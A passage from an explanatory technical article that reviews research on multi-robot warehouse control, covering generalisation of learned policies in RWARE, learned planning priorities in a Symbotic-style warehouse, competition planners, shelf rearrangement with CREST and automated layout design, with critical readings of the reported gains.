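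Their experiment with model size supports this. They trained networks with 116,000 to 13 million parameters, and scores on both training and held-out tasks improved consistently up to 6.2 million. When Formanek and colleagues trained Oryx on one task at a time, the smallest of these network widths worked best. Larger networks seem to help only when the recordings are varied.

More recordings of the same tasks helped much less. The largest dataset has 78,080 episodes per task, five times as many as the smallest, and about 246 million steps in total, compared with 48 million. Training scores improved with more data, but held-out scores soon stopped rising. Using only recordings from the last third of Sable's training also raised training scores but did little to improve held-out scores. Recordings from the first two thirds gave the worst results on both.

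This makes sense if the held-out tasks involve situations missing from the recordings. Another million steps with two robots on Tiny would contain very few traffic jams. An operator with a limited budget would probably gain more from recording one more kind of warehouse than from recording the same one for longer.

### Most of the test warehouses were familiar

The appendix of the InstaDeep study lists every task:

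| Warehouse | Team sizes in training | Team sizes in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2, 4, 8 | 16 |
| Small | 2, 4 | 16, 32 |
| Medium | 2, 8 | 16, 32 |
| Large | none | 16 |
| Extra large | 8 | 16, 32 |
| Giant | none | 32 |
| Colossal | none | 32 |
| Titanic | none | 16, 32 |

Seven of the twelve tests put a larger team in a warehouse used in training. The other five, on Large, Giant, Colossal and Titanic, change both the warehouse and the team size, so no test changes the warehouse alone.

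The published scores average over all twelve, so they can't show how well the models performed in a new layout. Separate scores for the two groups would not isolate the effect of layout either. If the models did worse on Giant with 32 robots than on Tiny with 16, the reason could be the building, the larger team or both. A cleaner test would train teams of eight in some warehouses and evaluate teams of eight in others.

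The unseen warehouses may also differ little from the training ones. For a robot trained on Medium, Large only adds one more row of the same shelf blocks. None of the standard sizes has sealed shelves by a wall or an extra goal cell in an unexpected place.

The larger teams are a severe test, however, because they are more crowded than any team in training. Sixteen robots on Tiny have about seven cells each, and 32 on Small have about six. The most crowded training task, eight robots on Tiny, has almost 14 cells per robot.

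Hidaoui and colleagues watched one model control two robots on Medium, a training task, and 32 robots on Medium, a task it had not trained on. The two robots spread out and crossed the warehouse quickly to find requested shelves. In the team of 32, robots that had finished a delivery moved out of the way to the bottom right-hand corner. This is impressive for a team four times as large as any in the recordings, and it suits a simulator in which one collision ends the episode. In the original RWARE, so many parked robots might reduce the number of deliveries.

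Adding training tasks may therefore have helped mainly because the added tasks had more robot traffic. A model trained only on recordings of two robots gets few examples of near-collisions, which are common in recordings of eight. Hidaoui and colleagues recommend training on varied team sizes as well as varied tasks, and their results support this more directly than they support training on varied layouts.

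### A bound on the loss in a new warehouse

Hidaoui and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for why more tasks help. They define regret as the best possible return in the test warehouse minus the return that the trained model earns there, and they prove that

regret ≤ ε_train + 2L · min d(zᵢ, z_test)

Here ε_train is the training error, the most by which the model falls short of the best policy in any training warehouse, and d is the distance from the test warehouse to the nearest training warehouse. For every possible policy, moving from one warehouse to another changes the return by at most a constant L times the distance between them.

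The proof has three steps:

1. Take the best policy for the test warehouse and move it to the nearest training warehouse. Its return falls by at most L · d.
2. In that training warehouse, the trained model is at most ε_train behind the best policy, and so at most ε_train behind this one.
3. Move the trained model to the test warehouse. Its return falls by at most L · d.

The bound is the sum of the three losses. More training tasks should reduce the distance to the nearest training task, and a larger network should reduce the training error.

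The weak point is the distance, which the paper defines as

d(z, z′) = max { |R_z − R_z′| + (γ · R_max / (1 − γ)) · D_TV(P_z, P_z′) }

The maximum is over every state and action. R_max is the largest reward in one step. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the next-state probabilities differ between the two warehouses. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two warehouses can never produce the same next state.

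Suppose two warehouses are identical except that one storage cell has moved. A particular cell, c, is for storage in the first warehouse and is part of an aisle in the second. A loaded robot at c tries to put its shelf down. In the first warehouse it always succeeds, and in the second it always fails, so D_TV is 1. With γ = 0.99, the setting used in training, and a maximum reward of 1, the distance is at least

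0.99 × 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 99

The largest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, which would require a delivery at every step forever. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to ε_train + 198L. No team can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if L is below about 0.5.

L can't be small enough to make the bound useful, because it has to cover every policy, including strange ones. For example, a team could first test whether c is a storage cell, then work as well as possible if it is and stop for good if it isn't. Its return would be close to the best possible in the first warehouse and about zero in the second, so L · d must be at least nearly as large as the best return. The bound doubles L · d, so the limit on the loss is at least nearly twice the best return.

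The distance also can't distinguish a small change from a large one. Its maximum is 100, with 1 from the rewards and 99 from the transitions. Moving one storage cell already adds 99, so rebuilding the entire warehouse can add at most 1 more. Almost every layout is therefore about as far as possible from every other, and an extra training warehouse reduces the distance only if it is nearly identical to the test warehouse. The theorem is correct, but it can't explain why eight tasks worked better than one.

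Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that their assumption about L may fail when tasks differ by abrupt structural changes, and moving a storage cell fits that description. It is still reasonable to think that training in a similar warehouse helps. But the measure of distance between warehouses would need to account for how often robots run into the difference, so that a moved cell in a quiet corner counts for less than a blocked main aisle.

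### Counting shelves and robots

The distance in the theorem is impractical to calculate, so Hidaoui and colleagues measured a simpler stand-in, which they call proxy coverage. They describe each task by a few numbers, scale each number to run from 0 to 1, and calculate

coverage = 1 − (distance from the test task to the nearest training task)

For RWARE, the description consists of the number of shelves and the number of robots, so moving shelves doesn't change it. Shelf-Shift would therefore be at distance zero from the original warehouse and have perfect coverage, provided the number of shelves stayed the same. Yet every method that Lee and colleagues tested on Shelf-Shift lost more than a third of its score. Goal-Shift would also have perfect coverage, since extra goal cells add no shelves.

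The stand-in does reflect the change in team size. Teams range from 2 to 32 robots, so each extra robot adds one thirtieth to the team-size part of the distance. The largest training team has eight robots, so every 32-robot test is at least 24/30 = 0.8 away from its nearest training task. Coverage for those six tests can't exceed 0.2, however many warehouses with eight or fewer robots the researchers add. For the six tests with 16 robots, the limit is about 0.73.

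Coverage and held-out scores both rose as the researchers added training tasks. But coverage can't fall when the training set grows, because adding a task can't make the nearest training task further away. Their rising together is therefore weak evidence for the theory. A better check would be whether the test tasks with higher coverage also have higher scores.

### Changing only the teammates

An experiment in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* keeps the warehouse fixed, so the effects of team size aren't confused with those of layout. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues trained four robots in the Tiny warehouse, then tested them there with up to ten robots. In some tests, half of the team came from a different training run.

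Their method, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), prepares each robot for teammates who behave worse than expected. During training, an adversary tries to lower the robot's return by changing how its teammates act. In the underlying theory, robot i maximises

min over p of { U(πᵢ, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, π₋ᵢ) }

U is the robot's expected return, π₋ᵢ is its teammates' actual behavior, and p is the adversary's version of that behavior. KL measures how much the two differ, so the adversary is penalized for making the teammates behave implausibly. A higher τ reduces this penalty and allows more harmful teammate behavior. As τ approaches zero, the adversary has to copy the real teammates, and training becomes almost ordinary IPPO.

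On RWARE, all the robots shared one policy, and the adversary took over one randomly chosen robot in each training episode. Qu and colleagues trained ten SRPO teams and ten IPPO teams for 20 million steps each. With four robots, SRPO did as well as IPPO. As they added robots, IPPO's delivery rate dropped quickly, which they attribute to more frequent collisions. With ten robots, SRPO had a higher delivery rate than IPPO, both when all ten shared a policy and when two groups of five came from different training runs.

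Since the shelves, aisles and goal cells never moved, the difference between the methods must come from how they handle more robots or unfamiliar ones. The experiment did not include a team trained with ten robots for comparison, so it is unclear how much of IPPO's drop was unavoidable on a floor with 11 cells per robot. Searching may also have become easier, because the request list would have grown from eight shelves to 20 if the researchers kept the easy setting's two requests per robot.

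SRPO's results can't be compared directly with InstaDeep's, because SRPO's robots act on their own observations and worked in the original simulator. Both studies suggest that teams cope better with a crowd if they have trained with more varied teammates, whether through recordings of several team sizes or through an adversary. But SRPO prepares robots only for changes in their teammates. Its adversary can make a robot block an aisle but can't move a shelf or a goal cell, so SRPO gives little reason to expect better results on a floor like Shelf-Shift.

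## Learned priorities in a Symbotic warehouse with altered aisles and docks

Zheng and colleagues, from MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic, built a model that decides only which robots have priority. A route planner with an up-to-date map works out where each robot drives. A policy that steers each robot directly would have to apply what it learned about the building at every step. The group trained the model on one floor and ran it unchanged on four altered versions of that floor. On all four, robots completed more tasks with the model's priorities than with random ones, though much of the system's performance came from the planner.

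### Finding paths for a whole fleet

In multi-agent path finding (MAPF), every robot has a starting cell and a destination, and a planner must find routes that never conflict. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at the same time or swap cells in one step, since they would collide. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly for a large fleet.

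In the lifelong version, each robot gets a new destination whenever it reaches one, and researchers measure throughput, the number of destinations the fleet reaches in a fixed time. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* proposed a framework that prevents collisions only within a limited time window and replans as new destinations arrive. It could plan for up to 1,000 robots in simulated warehouses, filling 38.9% of the empty cells.

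A MAPF planner has a complete map and every robot's position and destination, so it solves a different problem from an RWARE robot even when the warehouses look alike.

### Why the planning order matters

Prioritised planning routes the robots one at a time. The planner finds the best route for the first robot, then treats each planned robot as a moving obstacle when routing the rest. The method is fast, but a bad order can leave a robot with no route.

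Suppose an aisle is one cell wide and closed at the far end, with cells numbered 1 to 4 from its mouth. The aisle opens onto a strip of open floor, the deck, where cells S, D and E lie side by side and D is directly in front of the aisle. Robot A is at D and has to reach cell 4. Robot B is at cell 3 and has to reach E.

If A plans first, it drives straight in and arrives at step 4. B can't get past A, and it can't wait in cell 4 because A is due there, so the planner finds no route for B. If B plans first, both robots arrive:

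| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot B | 3 | 2 | 1 | D | E | E | E | E | E |
| Robot A | D | D | D | S | D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A moves aside for one step and arrives four steps later than it would have in an empty aisle.

When the planner that Zheng and colleagues use finds no route for a robot, it sends the robot along its shortest path anyway, and a repair procedure adds waits wherever two robots would collide. If A had priority in the example, A would enter cell 1 and B would move to cell 2. The repair would keep them from colliding but leave them stuck facing each other. Giving B priority at the next replanning would make A back out.

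With 120 robots, there are 120! possible orders, or nearly 7 × 10¹⁹⁸, so the planner can try only a tiny fraction of them.

### How the model chooses an order

The system replans every five steps:

1. It computes each robot's shortest path to its coming destinations, ignoring the other robots.
2. A neural network takes all these paths as input. It uses attention, a way of weighing parts of the input against one another, first along each path and then between robots.
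3. The network picks one robot after another until all of them are in order. In most tests, it produced five candidate orders.
4. The planner works out the next 20 steps under each order and keeps the order with the lowest cost:

   cost = (1/N) · Σ (eᵢ + 100 · sᵢ)

Here N is the number of robots, eᵢ is the length of robot i's path, and sᵢ is 1 if the planner found no route for that robot and 0 otherwise. The robots then follow the plan for five steps.

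Zheng and colleagues trained the network with PPO, using the reward

R = −(1/N) · Σ (dᵢ + 1000 · cᵢ + 1000 · sᵢ)

where dᵢ is robot i's average distance to its coming destinations and cᵢ is 1 if its plan for the next five steps is only to wait. Training with 120 robots took about four days on one graphics processor. A version that considered only the immediate reward learned faster but ended with lower throughput, which suggests that a good order has to allow for jams that have not formed yet.

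In the Symbotic warehouse, one central model makes a single decision for the whole fleet and the robots learn nothing, unlike in RWARE, where the robots learn to cooperate.

The trained model gave higher priority to robots in crowded areas. In one run with 100 robots, Zheng and colleagues used random priority orders until a jam had built up, then switched to the model. The fleet began completing more tasks about 15 replanning rounds later. Robots at the edge of the jam backed away from their destinations to let out the robots deeper inside.

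### The warehouse and the rival planners

The test floor has the general shape of a Symbotic warehouse, but not its exact dimensions. Obstacles fill 56.6% of it, compared with 15.3% of an Amazon-style map in the same study. A deck connects the inbound stations, outbound stations and storage aisles. Robots carry packages from inbound stations to aisles, or from aisles to outbound stations. The program chooses destinations at random and counts each one reached as a completed task.

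Zheng and colleagues gave every method one second of computing time per planning step. These are the average tasks per robot in 800 steps with 120 robots:

| Method | How it coordinates robots | Amazon-style | Symbotic-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH-CBS | searches for the best joint plan, conflict by conflict | 2.84 | 1.50 |
| RH-PBS | searches for priorities between pairs of robots | 3.37 | 1.76 |
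| PIBT | plans one step at a time, passing priority to robots in the way | 16.09 | 2.67 |
| Random orders | prioritised planning, best of five random orders | 21.74 | 8.21 |
| Longest trip first | prioritised planning, one order set by distance | 17.66 | 9.88 |
| WPPL | starts from PIBT's plan and improves parts of it | 23.59 | 10.05 |
| Learned orders | prioritised planning, best of five learned orders | 25.56 | 11.31 |

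Learned priority orders performed best on both maps. On the Symbotic map, though, a simple rule that puts the longest trip first beat random priority orders and came within 13% of the learned ones.

Each figure is an average over 16 runs with different starting positions and tasks. The differences between those runs don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the model again.

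### What the 25% gain compares

Learned priority orders raised throughput by an average of 25% over random orders. The gain depended heavily on crowding. Across two maps, three fleet sizes, and one or five candidate orders, it ranged from 3% with 80 robots on the Amazon-style map to 80% with 120 robots on the Symbotic floor.

The table does not support the claim in MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* that the 25% is a gain over traditional algorithms as well as random search. The learned model's advantage over WPPL, the strongest traditional planner at this density, was 8% on the Amazon-style map and 13% on the Symbotic floor.

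The advantage is even smaller when each method uses the fleet size and planning window that suit it best. With those settings, learned orders completed 1,740 tasks on the Symbotic floor with 100 robots, 4% more than RH-PBS (1,666 with 80 robots) and 8% more than random orders (1,611 with 100). Zheng told MIT News that even a 2 or 3% gain would have a huge impact in a giant warehouse.

With the standard 20-step window, learned priority orders completed about 1,540 tasks with 100 robots but only 1,360 with 120, so an operator with 120 robots would complete more tasks by leaving 20 idle. The layout tests used 120 robots, a density at which the planners perform poorly and learning has the most room to help.

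Symbotic's own system doesn't set robot priorities at random either. James Kuffner, the company's technology chief, writes in *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn't Robot Performance. It's the Traffic* that packages' delivery deadlines help determine which robots go first. The study did not test priorities based on deadlines, so its results don't show how much a Symbotic warehouse would gain. A large site has more than 1,500 robots, with well over 100 on each level, so the simulated fleet is about the size of one level's. According to MIT News, the method is still far from deployment. Symbotic funded the research, and two of its five authors work there.

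### The four altered layouts

Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 120 robots on the original Symbotic-style floor, then tested it zero-shot on four variants. They kept the fleet at 120 robots and the planning window at 20 steps.

| Layout | What changed | Expected effect on traffic | Lead over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter aisles | all aisles shortened equally | more contention near intersections | smaller |
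| Longer aisles | all aisles lengthened equally | longer corridors, queues at narrow points | among the largest |
| Docks swapped | inbound and outbound stations exchanged | the main flow reverses | smaller |
| Docks interleaved | inbound and outbound stations alternate along the edge | constant opposing streams | among the largest |

Learned orders beat random orders on every variant and beat RH-PBS by a wide margin. Zheng and colleagues chart the totals for the variants but do not print the numbers. On the original floor, the totals are about 1,357 tasks for learned orders, 985 for random orders and 211 for RH-PBS. RH-PBS is a weak rival because it breaks down at this density. WPPL would be a harder test, since it completed about 1,206 tasks on the original floor, but Zheng and colleagues do not mention it when discussing the variants.

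The lead was largest on two of the less familiar layouts. Zheng and colleagues point out that these layouts create more congestion, which gives a good order more to improve. The lead over random orders also grew with congestion on the unaltered floor, from 11% with 80 robots to 38% with 120. A larger lead on a variant is therefore not evidence that the model adapted better there.

Random orders help distinguish a harder layout from a failure to adapt. They use the same planner as the learned orders, so a layout that lengthens every trip lowers both scores. Because the learned orders stayed ahead, the model must have kept some useful knowledge. Measuring how much it lost would require a reference score from a model trained on each variant. Training these models would take about 16 days on one graphics processor, at four days each.

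### What the planner protects

The program gives each robot in the Symbotic-style warehouse its destination, so these robots, unlike those on Goal-Shift, don't have to discover where to deliver. As in the Kiva system, the route search uses the current map. Swapping the docks therefore can't send a robot to the old one, and longer or shorter aisles can't make a robot drive into a wall as long as the map is correct.

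The model's mistakes can therefore affect only the planning order. If its choices were no better than chance in a new layout, the fleet would perform about as well as it does with random orders, which is far better than the near-zero scores of some transferred RWARE teams. The planner also compares five candidate orders before using one, so a single bad order has little effect.

Despite this protection, a model that is consistently wrong could do worse than chance, for example by always giving low priority to the robots that are most stuck. Even the longest-trip rule, which is sensible, completed fewer tasks than a single random order on the Amazon-style map, both with 80 robots and with 100.

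The planner also fails often on a crowded floor. With 120 robots on the original Symbotic floor, the learned orders left at least one robot without a route in 97% of planning steps, compared with 99% for random orders, so the repair procedure added waits at almost every step. These repairs prevent collisions in the simulator, where robots keep exactly to schedule, but they can't guarantee that any robot will reach its destination.

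### Why the map has to stay the same size

The network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each cell of the map. When a robot's path crosses cell 160, the network looks up that cell's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers until they reflect how the cell affects traffic.

Changing the map's size breaks this lookup. If the cells are numbered row by row from zero, a cell in row 3 and column 10 has number 160 on a map 50 cells wide but number 190 on a map 60 cells wide. The larger map also has cells with no embedding. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept all four variants at the original width and height, and left other map sizes to future work.

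Even when the new warehouse is the same size, some cells may lack a useful embedding. If a cell held shelving during training and later becomes open floor, no training path crossed it, so its embedding still has its random initial values. The model seems to have handled this on the variants, perhaps because most of each path still crossed cells used in training. Trained embeddings could also be misleading, since a cell with little traffic in the old layout may be a bottleneck in the new one. The path-finding policy with a freshly computed table of distances, described earlier, avoids the problem because what it learns is not tied to numbered cells.

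### The League of Robot Runners

The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, shows how much planners can do without learning. Teams write software to coordinate simulated robots that continuously receive new tasks. In their 2026 call for entries, the organisers welcome every technical approach, including reinforcement learning, and report 1,513 submissions from 50 teams in the 2024/5 season.

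WPPL won the 2023 competition. According to *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024), robots in that competition had to turn in place, as RWARE robots do, and the organisers ranked teams on ten hidden problems.

Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, reran the top two entries from 2024, No Man's Sky and Kitty Knight, on a map with 819 open cells and scattered obstacles. Each planner had one second per step. The last column shows a planner written by an AI coding agent:

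| Robots | Open cells occupied | Steps | No Man's Sky | Kitty Knight | Agent-written planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 600 | 645 | 687 | 737 |
| 200 | 24% | 600 | 1,208 | 1,219 | 1,357 |
| 400 | 49% | 800 | 2,384 | 1,957 | 2,648 |
| 700 | 85% | 1,000 | 2,611 | 1,280 | 2,790 |
| 800 | 98% | 2,000 | 3,151 | 2,065 | 4,253 |

With 800 robots, the map has only 19 free cells, yet No Man's Sky completed more than 3,000 tasks. The most crowded RWARE tests described so far left about six cells per robot.

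Although planners don't need retraining, their performance still depends on conditions. Kitty Knight was ahead with 100 and 200 robots, but with 700 it completed fewer than half as many tasks as No Man's Sky. A planner chosen for its results with few robots could therefore be a poor choice for a crowded warehouse.

The agent-written planner beat the better of the two entries by 7% to 35%. The coding agent started from existing planners, including PIBT and WPPL, and repeatedly edited the code, ran simulations and looked for bottlenecks. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700. The finished planner uses no neural network while the robots are working, so engineers can read and test its rules. In simulations of a working warehouse built by the logistics company KNAPP, which employs several members of the team, another planner found this way completed 58.9% more orders than a tuned proprietary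 one.

After a layout change, operators could rerun the search on the new floor instead of retraining a policy, and check the resulting code before using it.

Learned policies can also compete with planners. *Learn to Follow* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) combined a path planner with a learned policy and tested it on maps absent from its training. It had higher throughput than other learned methods and a rule-based planner, and it ran about ten times as fast as a leading search-based planner. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless left such methods out of their comparison, saying they had not consistently beaten planners without learning.

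### What RWARE comparisons leave out

The RWARE benchmarks and layout tests described so far compare learned policies only with other learned policies. These comparisons can rank training methods, but they can't show whether the best method produces policies that run a warehouse well.

In the worked example, a round trip to a shelf d cells from the goal cell took 12 + 2d steps. If the average shelf on Tiny is about eight cells from the goal and reaching the next requested shelf takes six more steps, a robot that knew where everything was would need roughly 34 steps per delivery on an empty floor. MAPPO's robots took about 40 with four on the floor, so they may have been close to the limit. On Small, similar assumptions give about 46 steps, while MAPPO's robots took 74. By this estimate, a well-informed planner could deliver up to 60% more shelves on Small, though traffic would reduce the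 gain. Measuring the gain would require a planner that accounts for loaded robots being unable to drive under shelves. Nothing in RWARE's rules makes such a planner especially hard to write.

Such a planner could also provide the steadier reference score needed for altered floors. On Shelf-Shift, it could show whether it is worth having two robots work together to free a sealed shelf.

A planner with a full map has far more information than a robot that observes nine cells, so outperforming such robots would not make the planner a better decentralised method. Comparing the planner with InstaDeep's models is fairer, because those models need all the robots to share their observations at every step, and a warehouse where robots can do that could run a central planner instead.

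## Shelves moved on purpose: rearrangement and layout design

The robots that Lee and colleagues tested on Shelf-Shift had to detect shelf moves on their own. In a working warehouse, the operator usually decides where shelves go, so the control software can receive the new map before anything moves. Research on planned changes studies how to get shelves from one arrangement to another and how to choose an arrangement that justifies the effort of moving them.

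In dense storage, some rearranging happens on almost every trip. Amazon packs its shelves, called pods, into solid blocks, so a requested pod may be buried behind others. Robots can carry the obstructing pods to other blocks, which fills the travel lanes with loaded robots, or shuffle them within the block, which takes longer. In the simulations of *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, changing the balance between these methods took about four minutes to affect throughput. *Symbolic Planning and Multi-Agent Path Finding in Extremely Dense Environments* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats retrieval as a sliding puzzle, and its planners free deeply buried shelves in grids of up to 80 × 80 cells. The planners are given every shelf's position, so they handle requests for blocked shelves routinely.

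### CREST: robots that carry out a rearrangement

Moving hundreds of shelves at once is a larger version of the same problem. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CREST*, simulate robots that can drive beneath standing shelves when empty. The software has to prevent collisions between robots on the floor and also between the shelves above them. It has the start and end cell of every shelf. The tests cover three kinds of job, here on the medium-sized maps with 32 robots:

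| Job | What moves | Map | Shelves to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random to random | shelves in random cells go to other random cells | 48 × 48 | 230 of 460 |
| Staging to warehouse | incoming shelves go from a temporary zone to storage cells | 64 × 33 | 384 of 384 |
| Distributed and exchange | shelves scattered inside and outside the storage zones go to assigned storage cells | 47 × 45 | 403 of 672 |

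The third job represents rearrangement during operation, but no customer orders arrive in the simulation, so the robots never have to choose between delivering an order and moving a shelf.

CREST builds on an earlier method, MAPF-DECOMP, which first plans a path for every shelf as if shelves could drive themselves, then assigns robots to carry them. With 32 robots and hundreds of shelves, the planned timing breaks down immediately, because most shelves have to wait for a robot. What survives is each shelf's route and the order in which shelves pass through shared cells. If shelf P is due in cell X at step k of its route, and shelf Q is due there later, at step k′ of its own, the plan contains the constraint

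P(k + 1) → Q(k′)

In other words, P must have reached its next cell before Q enters X.

Suppose a robot carrying Q arrives next to X while P is still waiting for a robot. Under MAPF-DECOMP, the robot puts Q down and leaves for another job, so a robot has to come back for Q later. The basic version of CREST keeps the same routes and order, but once it has planned a path for P, it can calculate when P will clear X. If that is soon enough, Q's robot keeps holding Q.

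Three optional additions relax the plan itself:

- **Dependency switching** lets Q through X before P. Reversing one constraint can create a deadlock in which P waits for Q and Q waits for P, so the program looks for further reversals that remove it. It accepts the result only if no deadlock remains and the estimated finishing time is no later.
- **Group replanning** gives P a new route that stays out of X until Q has passed.
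- **Single replanning** recalculates the rest of Q's own route, which may contain a detour around shelves that have since moved.

Tan and colleagues ran 25 instances of each job. The table shows the average number of steps to finish when each lift or set-down takes one step, with the computing time in brackets. The computing times exclude the initial planning of shelf routes, for which the team allowed up to ten minutes on the staging and exchange jobs.

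| Job | MAPF-DECOMP | Basic CREST | CREST with all additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random to random | 674 (9 s) | 629 (7 s) | 587 (12 min) |
| Staging to warehouse | 1,329 (22 s) | 1,127 (15 s) | 1,033 (41 min) |
| Distributed and exchange | 1,260 (21 s) | 1,129 (22 s) | 1,025 (52 min) |

The paper also reports larger reductions of up to 40.5% in robot travel, 33.3% in finishing time and 44.4% in how often shelves change robots. The first two are normalised to leave out the travel that the original shelf plan already requires, which isolates the waste that CREST is meant to remove. The corresponding raw figures, which an operator would notice, are a 20.2% cut in total robot travel and the 22.3% cut in finishing time on the staging job.

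The additions are also slow to compute. On the staging job they save 94 steps over basic CREST, or less than two minutes at slightly more than a second per step, but they take about 40 more minutes of computing. The extra computing is worthwhile if it can run overnight, but not if the robots have to wait for it.

On the largest maps, Tan and colleagues report results only for the basic version. With it, 100 robots needed 7,448 steps to store 2,816 shelves, 16% fewer than with MAPF-DECOMP but still more than two hours of driving. The original MAPF-DECOMP code is unavailable, so the team had to write its own version, which weakens the comparison.

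### Designable RWARE: choosing the layout and the policy together

CREST takes the final arrangement as given. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models*, Li, Amir and Prorok (2026) let a program choose it while the robots learn. They modified RWARE into Designable RWARE (D-RWARE), in which shelf positions can vary. The test warehouse has four goal cells in the corners, and fifty shelves in four colours can go anywhere else. Robots carry boxes from the shelves to goals of the same colour. There are about 10⁵³ ways to place 50 objects on a 16 × 16 grid, too many to try them all.

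The layouts come from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into a finished example in small steps. The method, DiCoDe, works like this:

1. Before the robots start, the diffusion model learns from random valid layouts.
2. To propose a layout, it starts with noise and repeatedly estimates the finished layout. A second network, the environment critic, predicts how well the current robots would do there, and the program nudges the layout towards a higher prediction.
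3. The program corrects each estimate so that it obeys the rules, for example by keeping only the required number of shelves of each colour.
4. The robots practise in the proposed layouts, using MAPPO.
5. MAPPO's own critic, which receives the whole map during training, learns from that practice. The environment critic then learns to copy its estimates, by reducing

   Σ (V_env(θ) − average of V_MAPPO(s₀))²

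   where θ is a layout and s₀ is a starting state in it.

Copying matters because the robots keep changing. A layout's old delivery count reflects an earlier, less skilled team and some luck, while MAPPO's critic is updated from every step as the current team changes.

The program doesn't simply look for the single best layout, which could leave it stuck with an early favourite. It aims for a spread of layouts in which better ones are more common:

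probability of θ ∝ exp(ω · J(π, θ))

J is the expected return of the current policies π. With ω = 1, a layout with one more point of expected return would be about 2.7 times as likely. These are the boxes delivered per 500-step episode, averaged over nine training runs with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Boxes delivered |
|---|---|
| DiCoDe | 12.1 ± 0.2 |
| DiCoDe, with the critic learning from past episode scores | 10.9 ± 0.5 |
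| One random layout, never changed | 9.6 ± 0.6 |
| Earlier co-design method | 8.7 ± 0.4 |
| New random layouts throughout training | 6.9 ± 0.1 |

DiCoDe beat the earlier co-design method by 39%, using 20 million training steps where the earlier method used 60 million. Its final layouts put shelves near the goals of their own colour and left the borders clear, probably as lanes.

The 26% gain over an unchanging layout is harder to interpret because that layout was random. Real warehouses aren't laid out at random, and Li and colleagues report no score for neat rows of shelves with straight aisles. The result shows that a designed layout beats a random one, but the gain over a layout drawn by an engineer could be much smaller.

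The scores also can't be compared with the RWARE returns in earlier sections. D-RWARE robots move in any of four directions without turning, earn part of the reward for intermediate steps, and receive pointers to the nearest requested box, goal and empty shelf. These changes remove much of the searching that makes standard RWARE hard.

### Stress-relief annealing: layouts without simulation

For robots that follow a planner, the layout can be optimised without learning. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues argued in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) that earlier work had kept the shelves in regular patterns, or had judged layouts by average distance and missed congestion. Later methods of this kind mutate a layout at random, simulate the traffic, and keep the best results. The simulations take up most of the running time.

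Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Relief Annealing*, replace them with a calculation. For each cell v, they compute the share of trips whose shortest route passes through it, ℓ(v), given how often customers request each shelf. The busiest cell has the load ℓ*. Only one robot fits in a cell at a time, so robots can enter a cell at no more than some rate c, and the throughput λ has a ceiling:

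λ ≤ c / ℓ*

In the original 33 × 36 warehouse, 13.9% of trips crossed the busiest cell (ℓ* = 0.139). In simulations, c was about 0.73 entries per step, so the ceiling is 0.73 / 0.139, or about 5.2 tasks per step. In the optimised layouts, ℓ* fell to about 0.06, which raises the ceiling to about 12 tasks per step.

The algorithm moves one shelf at a time and tries to lower

E = αℓ* + L

where L is the average trip length and α balances the two terms. It rejects any move that would cut off a shelf or split the floor. It always accepts an improvement, and it sometimes accepts a worse layout early on, to avoid getting stuck.

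After 3,500 such steps, which took 19 minutes on one processor core, the warehouse could hold 300 to 350 robots before traffic jammed, up from about 175. Median throughput rose from 5.4 tasks per step with 175 robots to 9.7 with 300. The two evolutionary methods needed 25,000 simulations and about 25 hours on a 64-core machine, and did no better. With a faster planner in the simulations, they took about two and a half hours, so the time saved depends on the planner.

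Distance is a poor guide to layout because it ignores congestion. Without the congestion term (α = 0), the algorithm packed the most popular shelves into a dense central band, and all 100 test runs with 250 or 300 robots ended in gridlock.

Luo and colleagues optimised a separate layout for each pattern of demand, so it remains unclear how well a layout works when demand changes after the shelves are in place. Their robots also have to drive around shelves. On a Kiva-style floor, where empty robots drive under the shelves, traffic would spread differently and the calculation would need adjusting.

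Neither layout method accounts for the time it takes to move to the new layout. As a rough illustration, suppose the move took 1,000 steps, about as long as CREST's medium jobs, and stopped all deliveries. At 5.4 tasks per step, the warehouse would lose 5,400 tasks. The better layout, with the extra robots, would complete 4.3 more tasks per step and make up the loss in about 1,250 steps. If the improvement were small, or the operator changed the layout often, the warehouse might never recover those tasks.

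### Announced and unannounced changes

All these methods depend on somebody having the new map. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, calls such information context, and lists wall placement and the shape of the map as examples. A context-oblivious policy chooses an action from the observation s alone, while a context-aware policy also receives the context c:

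π(s) → a  versus  ϖ(s, c) → a

In the paper's smallest example, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if they differ. A policy that receives the context can always earn 1. If both contexts are equally common, a policy without it averages at most 0.5, however long it trains. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, make the same point with a goal that may be to the left or the right of an agent, much as a goal cell can move in RWARE.

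A robot can also work out the context from what happens to it. Suppose a loaded robot is in the middle of an aisle, the goal cell is five cells away at one end or the other, and turning takes no time. With a map, the robot takes five steps. Without one, it drives the wrong way half the time and then needs 15 steps, so it averages ten. A robot without memory averages ten on every trip. A robot that remembers where the goal is takes five steps on later trips, so the initial search lengthens its average trip most in short tests.

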